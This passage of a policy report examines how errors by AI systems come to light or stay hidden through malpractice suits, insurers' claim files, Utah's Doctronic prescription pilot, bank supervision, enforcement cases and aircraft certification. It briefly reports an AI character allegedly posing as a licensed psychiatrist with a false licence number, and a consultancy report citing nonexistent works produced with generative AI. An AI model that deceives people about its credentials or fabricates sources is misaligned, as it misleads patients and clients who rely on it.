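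A hospital can't make an existing document privileged by sending a copy elsewhere. The privilege also doesn't excuse the hospital from mandatory reports, so it must still tell the FDA about a death that a device may have caused. The act lets hospitals give the FDA privileged material about products the agency regulates, but that exception doesn't cover material about an AI scribe that isn't a device.

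A patient safety organisation may be the only body that collects reports about AI scribes from different hospitals. It can warn its members about a faulty scribe and publish findings that don't identify patients, staff or hospitals, but it can't order a recall and doesn't have to tell the public. A hospital that uses the same scribe but doesn't belong to such an organisation may never hear of the problem.

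## Lawsuits and insurers' claim files

A patient who can't see a hospital's confidential reports can still sue, and a trial can end in a public finding about what went wrong. Few injuries lead to a trial, and the insurers who pay the claims learn much more about what happened than the public does.

### From injury to public record

Before filing a claim, a patient has to suspect that an error caused the injury. *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio et al., 1991) compared hospital records in New York with malpractice claims. It identified 280 patients injured by negligent care, eight of whom had filed a claim. Adjusted to represent the whole state, the rate was about 1.5%.

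A patient who suspects an error then needs a lawyer. American malpractice lawyers usually work for a share of the award and pay expert witnesses up front, so they turn down cases with small losses. The record may not show that software drafted a note or gave a scan low priority, so a lawyer can win the case against the doctor without learning that AI played a part.

*Outcomes of Medical Malpractice Litigation Against US Physicians* (Jena, Chandra and colleagues, 2012) followed about 10,000 claims handled by one national insurer. About 55% led to a lawsuit, and only 4.5% of those lawsuits were decided by a trial verdict. Combined with the New York figure, this suggests about one verdict for every 2,600 negligent injuries, though the estimate is crude because the studies cover different decades and places. Courts dismissed many of the other suits, which leaves an accusation on the public record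 but usually no finding about the care.

Settlements often restrict what patients can disclose. Sage, Jablonski and Thomas (2015) found nondisclosure terms in 110 of the 124 University of Texas health system malpractice settlements they examined (*Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Medical Malpractice Settlements by a Large Academic Health Care System*). Of those 110, 29 barred the patient from reporting the matter to regulators.

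In *Claims, Errors, and Compensation in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006) found that malpractice claims closed an average of five years after the injury, and a third took six years or more. At that average pace, a claim over a note that an AI scribe wrote in 2025 would close around 2030. The lack of public malpractice cases over AI scribes is therefore weak evidence that the scribes are safe.

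### What the claim counts contain

*Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024) reports an early search of American court decisions, which found 51 cases of physical injury involving software. The search included ordinary programs because courts had decided so few cases about AI. Some patients blamed defects in software used to manage care, others blamed doctors who had relied on a program's advice, and others blamed faulty software inside devices such as surgical robots. The search covered only written decisions, so it missed most settlements.

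Insurers' files also cover settlements. Candello, a national database that pools malpractice claims from many insurers and hospitals, holds over 12,000 diagnosis-related cases closed between 2015 and 2024, with losses of about $4 billion. Its 2025 article on AI uses these cases to show where AI might prevent errors. The article doesn't give the number of cases in which AI contributed to an error, or indicate whether the people who code the claims record AI use. Even if they do, most cases closed by 2024 involve injuries that happened before AI scribes were common.

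Candello advises clinicians to record when and how they use AI recommendations, mainly as a defence against lawsuits. Such notes would also let claims analysts see which cases involved AI. Without them, an insurer would have to reconstruct the software's role years later, and it has little reason to pay for that if the doctor is liable anyway.

By themselves, rising malpractice claims are poor evidence of AI errors. *Industry and Company News*, a newsletter from the large malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, reports that claims against the company's insured physicians are becoming more frequent for the first time in two decades. In the same newsletter, the chief operating officer discusses how AI is beginning to influence malpractice, but the company doesn't connect the two developments or publish a count of AI claims.

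In a 2026 survey by EPIC Insurance Brokers & Consultants, seven of 13 legal malpractice insurers said AI-related claims had increased over the past year. The survey's author told Snape (2026), in *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*, that in earlier years insurers had worried about AI but seen no claims. The broker's announcement doesn't give the number of claims or define "AI-related", so the increase could be one claim per insurer or a hundred. Snape also cites an industry report in which 69% of legal professionals said they used generative AI for work, up from 31% a year earlier. Claims could therefore have doubled without the tools becoming less reliable or their users more careless.

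The survey is still valuable because it covers a part of the profession that rarely appears in court sanctions. Most of Pfefferkorn's sanction cases involve small practices, whereas these 13 insurers cover more than 80% of the 200 largest American firms. Business deals and estate work account for most of their claims and the largest losses. Judges seldom see the documents from this work, so an insurer may be the first outsider to learn that AI made an error in a contract. It isn't public whether any of the new AI claims involve such work.

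### The TruDi lawsuits

Two patients in Texas had strokes after sinus operations by the same surgeon, who used TruDi, the navigation system with over 100 reports in the FDA's files. Both sued Acclarent, which sold the system. Erin Ralph, whose operation was in June 2022, filed in state court in Dallas. Donna Fernihough, whose operation was in May 2023, filed in federal court in Fort Worth.

Ralph alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon about where his instruments were. Her lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he did not know he was near the carotid artery, which supplies the brain. Fernihough alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI in the product as a marketing tool, that the surgeon warned of unresolved problems, and that the company accepted a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters couldn't establish whether the surgeon gave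 that warning.

Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it distributed TruDi but didn't design or make it. Acclarent's owner also disputes that the AI caused any injury. Causation looks like the harder issue for the patients, who have to show that the machine learning affected the instrument positions shown to the surgeon. An 80% goal would be damning if it applied to that display, but much less so if it applied to an optional planning feature.

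The surgeon would normally be well placed to explain what the screen showed, but he had consulted for Acclarent since 2014 and received more than $550,000 from the company through 2024, including at least $135,000 related to TruDi. His lawyer told Reuters that he couldn't comment because of patient privacy and the litigation.

Both suits were still under way in early 2026. That February, a federal judge in Fort Worth urged the two sides in a case that matches Fernihough's to resolve a dispute over access to evidence themselves, as Mealey's reported in *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (2026). The dispute was still unresolved more than two and a half years after the second operation. Protective orders bar the public from seeing the surgeon's records in one case and the material supporting the claims in the other. If the parties settle, engineers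 at other companies may never learn whether the AI was at fault.

### How insurers could expose errors

An insurer sees claims from many clients. If 20 hospitals use the same AI tool and the same fault injures one patient at each, an insurer that covers all 20 can see a pattern where each hospital sees only one injury. The insurer can then warn its clients, raise premiums for those that use the tool, or refuse to cover it.

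Anaesthesia is the most encouraging precedent. In the 1980s, American anaesthesiologists began reading insurers' closed claims to find common causes of injury. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) credits this Closed Claims Project with helping to bring about a sharp fall in deaths. Better monitoring equipment spread in the same years, so it is hard to know how much the claims files contributed, although evidence from them helped justify the equipment. Reviewers could learn a lot from a file because it described the patient, the drugs and the sequence of events. A file on an AI error would need to record the tool, its version and its output.

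Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database of AI incidents, set prices partly by how systems perform in tests, and require a structured technical report before settling major claims. The lead author works for a company that insures AI, so he has a stake in the idea. The last proposal would do the most to surface errors, because clients would have to report what happened, while the evidence is fresh, to get their claims settled.

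Most insurers don't currently count losses caused by AI separately. Much of the risk from AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) falls under what insurers call *silent coverage*, where the policy neither mentions AI nor excludes it. Insurers therefore record a loss caused by AI as an ordinary professional or general liability claim.

### How insurers could bury them

Some insurers are responding by excluding AI losses from their policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Trout and colleagues object that exclusions leave businesses without support when they need it most.

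Exclusions also give insurers a strong reason to look for AI involvement, since proving it lets them refuse a claim. The client has an equally strong reason to describe the error as an ordinary human slip. So does the injured person's lawyer, who wants the insurer to pay and can often choose which mistake to plead. If a doctor approved a false AI-written line without reading it, the complaint can accuse the doctor of keeping careless records. Because the client controls most of the evidence, I expect broad exclusions to hide more AI errors than they reveal.

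The insurer and its client can also run an investigation through lawyers. Communications made to obtain legal advice are privileged, and so is much of the material prepared for a lawsuit. If a lawyer hires the technical experts, the client has a better chance of keeping their report from the other side.

### What happened with cyber insurance

Insurance against hacking is a useful test because it also involved fast-changing software and little past data. At first, it was similarly unclear what policies covered. After the NotPetya malware hit the drug company Merck in 2017, Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under property policies, and its insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied. The last of the insurers settled in January 2024.

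Cyber insurers improved some of their clients' defences, as optimists about insurance expect. When ransomware losses climbed around 2020, they raised prices and began to insist on basic protections such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

They did much less to reveal why attacks succeeded. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than 60 people in the field and found that lawyers often direct the investigation after a breach, tell the technical experts not to put recommendations in writing, and limit who within the company sees the findings. Many lawyers also refuse to give the insurer a written account. One cause was a 2020 ruling that made the bank Capital One give its outside experts' report to customers who were suing over a breach, which led lawyers to avoid creating such reports.

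Insurers got clients to improve their security but didn't get them to explain their breaches, which resembles Arlen and Kraakman's distinction between prevention and monitoring. AI errors may surface even less often than data breaches. Every American state requires companies to tell people about certain breaches of their personal data, so the public usually learns that a breach happened. A company whose AI drafts a defective contract has no comparable general duty to disclose the error.

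### Chatbots accused of practising without a licence

Malpractice insurance is written for licensed professionals. When a chatbot advises someone directly, no such professional may be involved, and a state or a private party can accuse the chatbot's maker of practising without a licence.

The company DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". MillerKing, a Chicago law firm, sued it in 2023 for practising law without a licence, but a federal judge dismissed the case because the firm hadn't shown that DoNotPay harmed it. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, then accused DoNotPay of never testing whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

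The makers of general chatbots now face similar accusations. In March 2026, the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in Chicago, alleging that ChatGPT had acted as an unlicensed lawyer for a woman who tried to reopen a disability case she had already settled. Nippon says it had to respond to many baseless filings. In May, Pennsylvania sued the maker of Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. The state alleges that one character told an investigator it was a licensed psychiatrist and gave an invalid licence number.

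In the Nippon case, as in many cases involving fake citations, the complaint comes from the user's opponent, who had to pay lawyers to answer the chatbot's work. The user may have been satisfied with the advice. Pennsylvania found its evidence by sending someone to look, so it didn't need an injured patient to come forward.

These suits won't reveal much about how often chatbots are wrong, because the court has to decide what kind of service the chatbot provided. Giving medical advice without a licence is illegal even if the advice is perfect, though advice that is general enough may not count as practising medicine, however bad it is. The action against DoNotPay exposed more about quality because it involved an advertising claim, and whether such a claim is true depends on whether the product works.

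### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah permits some companies to do what Pennsylvania is suing over. A 2024 law allows the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to temporarily waive particular rules for individual companies. In October 2025 the office signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The AI checks the patient's identity and a photograph of the old label, asks about side effects and other medicines, and either recommends the renewal or sends the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

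The state can waive only its own rules. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law doesn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

#### Review, liability and reporting

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite its title, reduces human review in three phases. Doctors approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy, and then they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, counts the first phase among the pilot's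 meaningful safeguards, though 250 patients spread over 190 drugs average little more than one patient per drug. The state has since changed the rule, so each group of medicines now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can move to the next phase.

One of Doctronic's founders described a faster reduction, telling Fortune (2026) that the company would randomly sample 10% of renewals after the first phase. For 1,000 patients with one renewal each, that would mean about 100 checks instead of the 1,000 in the agreement.

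Patients keep their right to sue, and every renewal carries a licensed physician's name. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* add that companies must either carry insurance for malpractice by the AI or show that they can cover the losses themselves. The Doctronic agreement calls for adequate financial resources but doesn't mention insurance, though Fortune reports that the company has a malpractice policy covering the AI itself. If claims come in, its insurer will at least know that each one involves AI, whereas malpractice insurers usually don't know whether a claim does.

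The state also says that licensing standards for the professionals involved are "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with the agreement, in which the licensing division promises not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that the AI handled. A patient could still sue that physician, but a complaint to the licensing authority would probably not lead to discipline.

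The reporting terms are stricter than those for most medical AI. Each month, Doctronic must tell the state how many requests the AI accepted and refused and how often doctors agreed with it, and include a random sample of cases. It must also report every complaint and any harm it learns of from a renewal. These reports give the state the exposure figures missing from the FDA's reports and from Charlotin's database. The state also learns of errors that hurt nobody, because the doctors review renewals whether or not a patient complains.

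#### The first results

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page said that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system had found potential vulnerabilities. The state thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary users.

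The absence of serious incidents is only partly reassuring. If 250 patients had used the system without a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% at the usual 95% confidence level. Incidents may also go unreported if patients whose drug slowly stops working blame the illness.

In May 2026, Doctronic published figures for the first five months of its pilot. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved 97% of the recommendations.

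For every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

| AI's decision | Doctors' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| | Only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Don't renew (280) | Doctor agreed | 193 |
| | Doctor thought the AI too cautious | 87 |

The 97% agreement rate is biased upward because a second doctor looked only at cases where the first had doubts, so the second review could raise the rate but never lower it. Another doctor might have questioned some of the 655 renewals that the first doctor approved, but no one reviewed those again. The sample was small, all the reviewers worked for Doctronic, and they judged each case on information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the doctor might not have known. The state has started an independent review.

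The choice of figure could decide whether a system advances. Utah requires at least 95% agreement before it relaxes review in its newer pilots, in which AI may diagnose and treat a few simple conditions. Doctronic isn't subject to that threshold, but it would fail at 91% and pass at 97%. Doctronic has also advertised a 99.2% match with doctors, but that figure comes from its own study of treatment plans in 500 urgent-care consultations, which is a different task from renewing prescriptions.

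A founder told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic could "tune the system" to refuse fewer patients. That would help some of the 87 patients the AI turned away too cautiously, but it could also let through some of the 193 it rightly stopped. The monthly reports should quickly show a drop in needless refusals, but they will show a rise in mistaken approvals only if reviewers keep checking enough approvals.

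#### The medical board's objection

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot in April 2026. The board had learned of it only after it had started. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials refused because doctors were still approving every renewal. They offered to show the board the agreement rates and to consult it on later proposals, and the two sides have since formed a working group.

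Doctronic's first term was due to end in October 2026, and the state had to decide whether to let it continue. Utah was expanding the programme by then. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) describes three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two of the state's main health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. In the pilots that let AI start a treatment, companies must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to reviewing every case.

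## Bank supervision, financial enforcement and audit

Like the officials overseeing Doctronic in Utah, bank examiners can see errors that hurt nobody. They can read a bank's own tests of its models and ask for more, but they keep almost everything they find confidential.

### How a bank is supposed to catch a bad model

Suppose a bank uses a statistical model to predict which applicants will repay a loan. From 2011, American banks organised their checks on such models around SR 11-7, guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the agency that supervises national banks. It describes four main checks:

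1. The bank keeps an inventory of its models, recording what each one is for and where it should not be used.
2. People who did not build the model examine its data, assumptions and results. They need enough expertise and authority to make the developers change it.
3. Staff compare the model's predictions with what happens. If it predicted 400 defaults among 10,000 borrowers and there were 600, it may have drifted.
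4. Internal auditors verify that the other three checks took place and report to the board.

The third check misses applicants the model refused who would have repaid. The bank can see when borrowers it approved default, but it has no repayment records for people it turned away. It could find some of these mistakes by lending to a small random sample of the applicants its model rejects, but it would lose money on some of those loans.

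A chatbot that explains mortgages to customers is even harder to monitor this way, because later defaults don't show whether its explanations were right. Someone has to read a sample of its answers.

### What replaced the 2011 guidance

The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other documents they withdrew, including 1997 guidance on how to examine credit-scoring models.

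The new guidance, summarised in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), still covers validation, monitoring and governance. But the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for ignoring it. Guidance was never law, but examiners had used the 2011 version as a standard when criticising banks.

The agencies left out generative AI and AI agents because these are "novel and rapidly evolving", and promised to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI. They also left out software that follows fixed rules not based on statistical theory.

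In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for generative AI and agents, which it calls "Super Intelligence", following a recent executive order. The framework ties the strength of a bank's controls to the damage an error could do, so a simple agent that can move money may need tighter control than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. It creates no expectations or enforceable standards for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

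| Document | Statistical models | Generative AI and agents | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 (2011) | Covered | Written before they were in use | Guidance that examiners used when criticising banks |
| Interagency guidance (April 2026) | Covered, mainly for banks over $30 billion | Excluded | No criticism for failing to follow it |
| OCC framework (November 2026) | Mostly left to the April guidance | Covered | Considerations for examiners, no requirements for banks |

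Examiners can still ask about generative AI, and banks still have to obey lending and consumer law when they use it. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported in June that AI had become a topic in routine examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes a set of questions, document requests and risk tiers for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks.

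Much of supervisors' recent attention has gone to security. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that American regulators are asking whether banks use Chinese-developed technology, rely on AI agents in cyber defence and can control increasingly autonomous systems. Good answers to these questions would not show whether a bank's model refuses people it should accept.

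### Why the findings stay confidential

An examiner who finds a serious flaw in a bank's lending model may issue a "matter requiring attention", a written finding that the bank has to address. The finding is confidential supervisory information, a category that Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) describes as examination records and correspondence protected by the bank examination privilege. The public normally can't get the finding through a freedom of information request, because an agency's conclusions about a bank are generally exempt (OCC, 2026).

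Under the OCC's existing rules, a bank needs permission to disclose almost any confidential supervisory information, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *OCC Proposes Sweeping Reforms to Confidential Supervisory Information and FOIA Disclosure Rules* (2026). A bank that learns from its examiner of a fault in a purchased model therefore can't forward the examiner's report to other banks that bought the model without permission.

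The usual defence of this secrecy is that banks are more open with examiners who won't publish what they hear, and that a published criticism could frighten depositors. The first argument resembles the case for NASA's aviation reporting scheme, but NASA publishes its reports with the names removed so that other pilots can learn from them. Bank supervisors mostly publish general accounts of risk, which rarely contain enough detail for another bank to recognise the same fault in its own model.

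In summer 2026 the FDIC and the OCC proposed letting banks share this material with affiliates, service providers and merger partners without asking permission each time. A bank could then show an examiner's criticism of an AI model to the company that sold it, and the company could fix the model for all its customers, though the public still wouldn't see the criticism.

The OCC has published its policy on issuing findings for the first time, according to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*. The standard has become more demanding. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism, because she fears they will obstruct oversight of AI. If examiners now record fewer model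 problems, that won't be good evidence that the models have improved.

### Two Sigma's investment models

Enforcement actions make public some of what supervisors keep confidential. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment firms, settled a case against the hedge fund manager Two Sigma over weak controls on who could change its models. These were statistical programs, not language models, that forecast how securities would perform and helped decide what to buy and sell.

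Employees had recognised the weakness by March 2019, according to the SEC's order, but the firm didn't address it until August 2023. In a later complaint against Jian Wu, who built some of the models, the SEC alleges that he secretly manipulated at least fourteen of them between November 2021 and August 2023. If that is right, the firm had more than two and a half years to fix the weakness before he used it.

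Wu allegedly told Two Sigma that his models produced unique forecasts when his changes had made them effectively copy other models. Comparing each model's forecasts with the market, as in the third check above, might not catch this, because a copy of an accurate forecast is equally accurate. The harm is that the copied forecast gets too much weight. If a fund weights ten models equally and one copies another, the copied forecast gets a fifth of the weight instead of a tenth. To find the problem, someone would have to compare the models with each other or check their live settings against the approved ones.

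The public first heard of the matter in October 2023. Reuters' *Two Sigma tells clients of $620 million in unexpected gains, losses* (2023), relaying a Wall Street Journal story, said the firm had told clients about unauthorised adjustments and that the SEC was looking into them. The SEC's order revealed 15 months later that employees had known of the underlying weakness since 2019.

Two Sigma seems to have disclosed the weakness because it had to explain large, unexpected investment results to clients. It repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties without admitting or denying the findings. Between 2019 and late 2021, the weakness had apparently cost clients nothing, so nobody outside the firm had an obvious reason to ask about it.

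Two Sigma also discouraged employees from telling the SEC themselves. The order found that the firm made departing employees declare that they had not filed a complaint with any government agency. Someone who had already reported the problem would have had to lie or reveal the complaint to the firm.

### Earnest's lending decisions

Earnest, a student loan company rather than a bank, agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations of unfair lending, which it denies. Its first model for refinancing student loans was a simple scorecard for which people chose the variables and how many points each was worth, but *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) presents the case as one about AI models.

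One variable Earnest used until September 2017 was the average default rate at the applicant's college. *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's settlement with Earnest, alleges that this variable affected approvals and loan terms and made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalised than white applicants. Under a separate rule, Earnest automatically refused applicants who had neither citizenship nor a green card until June 2023.

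Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could override the scorecard. The company had no written policy on when they should do so and did not routinely record their reasons. Earnest then designed the model for its new student loans at least partly to reproduce the earlier refinancing decisions. If those decisions were unfair, the new model would have learned to repeat them.

Earnest's staff knew which variables they were using, and internal messages discussed individual underwriters' biases. But the company may not have known the overall effect, because it allegedly never tested its models for *disparate impact*, meaning worse results for one group under a rule that appears to treat everyone alike. Earnest's policy required that its compliance officer receive written confirmation that each new lending criterion was fair, but the officer never received any.

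The attorney general alleges that Earnest "knew or should have known" its conduct was unfair. Under that standard, a company can't escape blame by not checking its own conduct. Economic theory suggests such a standard as a remedy for deliberate ignorance.

The state's investigation forced the disclosure. By the time of the settlement, Earnest had not used the college variable for nearly eight years or the immigration rule for two. The settlement omits what prompted the investigation, how many people were denied loans because of these practices and how far approval rates differed by race. Any confidential information Earnest gave the investigators stays private, so the public knows what kind of flaw the state alleged but not how large it was.

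Earnest must now inventory its models and test them for fairness every year, much as a large bank would. It must also keep a record of each decision for four years and let employees report concerns about bias without repercussions. These duties also cover fixed rules like the one on immigration status. Federal bank regulators' new definition of a model would probably exclude that rule, because the rule involves no statistics.

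### What a refusal letter can reveal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to know the specific reasons. Someone with a high salary who is told that her income is too low knows at once that something is wrong.

This works only if the lender's stated reasons are true. Earnest's employees had to pick a reason from a drop-down menu that at times left out educational factors the models were using. When the real reason was missing, they picked another. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons, but it sometimes produced none. An employee then had to work out why the lending model had refused the applicant, but couldn't see how it had reached the decision. An applicant given the wrong reason might have spent months fixing a part of her finances that had nothing to do with the refusal.

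Even accurate rejection letters don't show bias. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants are equally likely to repay, but 300 of the Black applicants and 100 of the white applicants went to colleges with high default rates. If the model refuses half of each group's applicants from those colleges, it turns away 150 Black applicants and 50 white ones. All 200 get the same letter, which truthfully gives their college as the reason. The threefold difference appears only when someone collects the decisions and sorts them by race.

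American lenders generally can't ask applicants about race except for mortgages, so a student lender that wants to compare outcomes by race has to estimate it from names and addresses. Mortgage lenders must collect the information, and the government publishes much of it. Outsiders can therefore look for unequal mortgage approvals, but they have no comparable data on student loans.

A difference in approval rates also doesn't prove that a model is wrong. A lender could argue that the college variable helps predict defaults. Critics could reply that using it means judging applicants by what other students did, and that the applicant's own income and debts would predict defaults nearly as well with less harm. Settling the argument requires testing the model with and without the variable, which the attorney general says Earnest never did.

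An individual complaint can still start the right investigation. In 2019 a software developer complained publicly that the Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit. The couple's two limits could not show whether the card discriminated unlawfully, but the complaint prompted New York's financial regulator to examine data on nearly 400,000 applicants. The regulator reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination, though it criticised the card's customer service and lack of transparency.

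Fewer federal officials now look for such patterns. In July 2025, the OCC told its examiners to stop checking banks for disparate impact. Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* describes the Earnest settlement, reached that same month, as an example of states acting while federal enforcement shrinks. The chance that a lender's disparate impact is discovered may therefore depend increasingly on where its customers live.

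### Incident reports, complaints and surveys

Banks must report some technical failures quickly. American banks must tell their regulators about a serious breach within 36 hours (Pape, 2026, *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*). The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers a wider range of financial firms. They must send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. They must then send an intermediate report and a final one.

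The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) defines an incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of a firm's systems and harms its data or services. If an AI agent deletes payment records, the firm may well have to report it. If a credit model runs normally but underestimates the incomes of self-employed people, the firm probably doesn't have to report the error, because its systems are still secure. European authorities must report on major incidents each year, but only in aggregate and without identifying firms, so the public may see a reported AI failure only as part of a total.

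The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has published millions of consumer complaints, many with the customer's own description of what happened. It sorts them by product and problem, and they don't reliably show whether AI was involved because the customer usually has no way of knowing.

Surveys are better at measuring how widely firms use AI. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of responding British firms said they already used AI, and 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, often because another company had supplied it. A firm that only partly understands a model is less able to tell whether a bad decision came from the model, the data or a member of staff.

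FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, found in its 2026 oversight report that firms used generative AI mostly to summarise documents and extract information. It warned of fabrications and bias and recommended testing and monitoring. Neither FINRA nor the British survey counted errors, so their publications are better evidence of where firms are exposed to AI failures than of how often those failures occur.

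### Auditors who use AI

An auditor is licensed to examine a company's accounts and sign an opinion on them. Auditors increasingly use software, some of it AI, to search for unusual transactions. If the software misses a false entry, the auditor may sign off on accounts that contain it.

In June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council, Britain's audit regulator, published a review of how the country's six largest audit firms approve automated tools, including those that use AI. The firms had procedures for certifying a tool before staff could use it, but they did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality. Some tracked how often staff used the tools, but usage doesn't show whether audits got better or worse.

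Measuring the effect takes deliberate work because the serious errors are the entries the tool fails to flag. Suppose a tool scans a million transactions and flags 200, and the auditors examine those 200. They will quickly find the false alarms. If the tool missed 50 fraudulent transactions among the other 999,800, a random check of 1,000 of them would have about a 5% chance of including at least one fraud. A firm would learn more by planting known false entries in test data and counting how many the tool finds.

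Companies that hire auditors rarely see such failures, and the public sees fewer, because auditors' working papers are confidential. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also keeps an inspector's criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. This gives firms a reason to fix problems, but other firms that use the same tool may never hear about the fault.

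Consulting reports can be easier to check than audit files. In 2025 Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a government report, after an academic noticed that the report cited works that didn't exist. The corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI model. The academic could check the references because the government had published the report. If the same error had been in an audit file, only the firm's own reviewers and perhaps an inspector would have had the chance to catch it.

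## Aircraft certification and aviation safety reports

An aircraft maker has to get its software approved before using it, whereas a bank can start using a model and discuss it with examiners later. Many faults in aircraft software should therefore be found before any passenger is at risk, though they will mostly be recorded in confidential files.

### How aircraft software gets approved

Engineers first ask what would happen if a function failed. FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, explains that airliner failures fall into five hazard classes, which correspond to five levels of rigour in developing the software. For an airliner, they look like this:

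| Hazard class | Example | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Software level | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | The aircraft crashes | 1 in a billion | A | Every branch, and every condition that can change a decision |
| Hazardous | A few people suffer serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million | B | Every branch |
| Major | The crew's workload rises sharply | 1 in 100,000 | C | Every statement |
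| Minor | The crew has to change a routine plan | 1 in 1,000 | D | No minimum |
| No safety effect | A seat-back screen freezes | No limit | E | No minimum |

Nobody can confirm the strictest rate by flying, since a billion flight hours is about 114,000 years. The rates work best for parts that break at random, but software fails the same way whenever the same conditions recur, so regulators mostly judge how carefully the company developed and checked it. According to *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023), the main document American, European and Canadian authorities use for this is DO-178C, the software standard that Kierans and colleagues praised for its traceability.

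Suppose an aircraft has to warn its crew when it can't stop on the remaining runway. Engineers break that requirement into smaller ones, such as calculating the stopping distance from speed, weight and runway surface. For each one, programmers write code and testers write tests. A reviewer can then trace any line of code to its requirement. If the program has separate branches for dry, wet and icy runways and nobody tests the icy one, the coverage report will show that the branch never ran.

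### Why a neural network does not fit

A neural network computes its outputs using a large set of numbers called weights. A training program, not an engineer, sets the weights by adjusting them until the outputs match a set of examples. If a network calculated the stopping distance, no particular weight would correspond to ice. The FAA writes that a network may have thousands of weights doing basic arithmetic that nobody can trace to a requirement.

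Coverage tests also stop being useful for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so one simulated landing on a dry runway could produce 100% coverage without any test on a wet or icy one. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) works through the level C objectives for a network that reads airport signs. It finds no relevant coverage measure for the network and leaves coverage of the network's source code out of scope.

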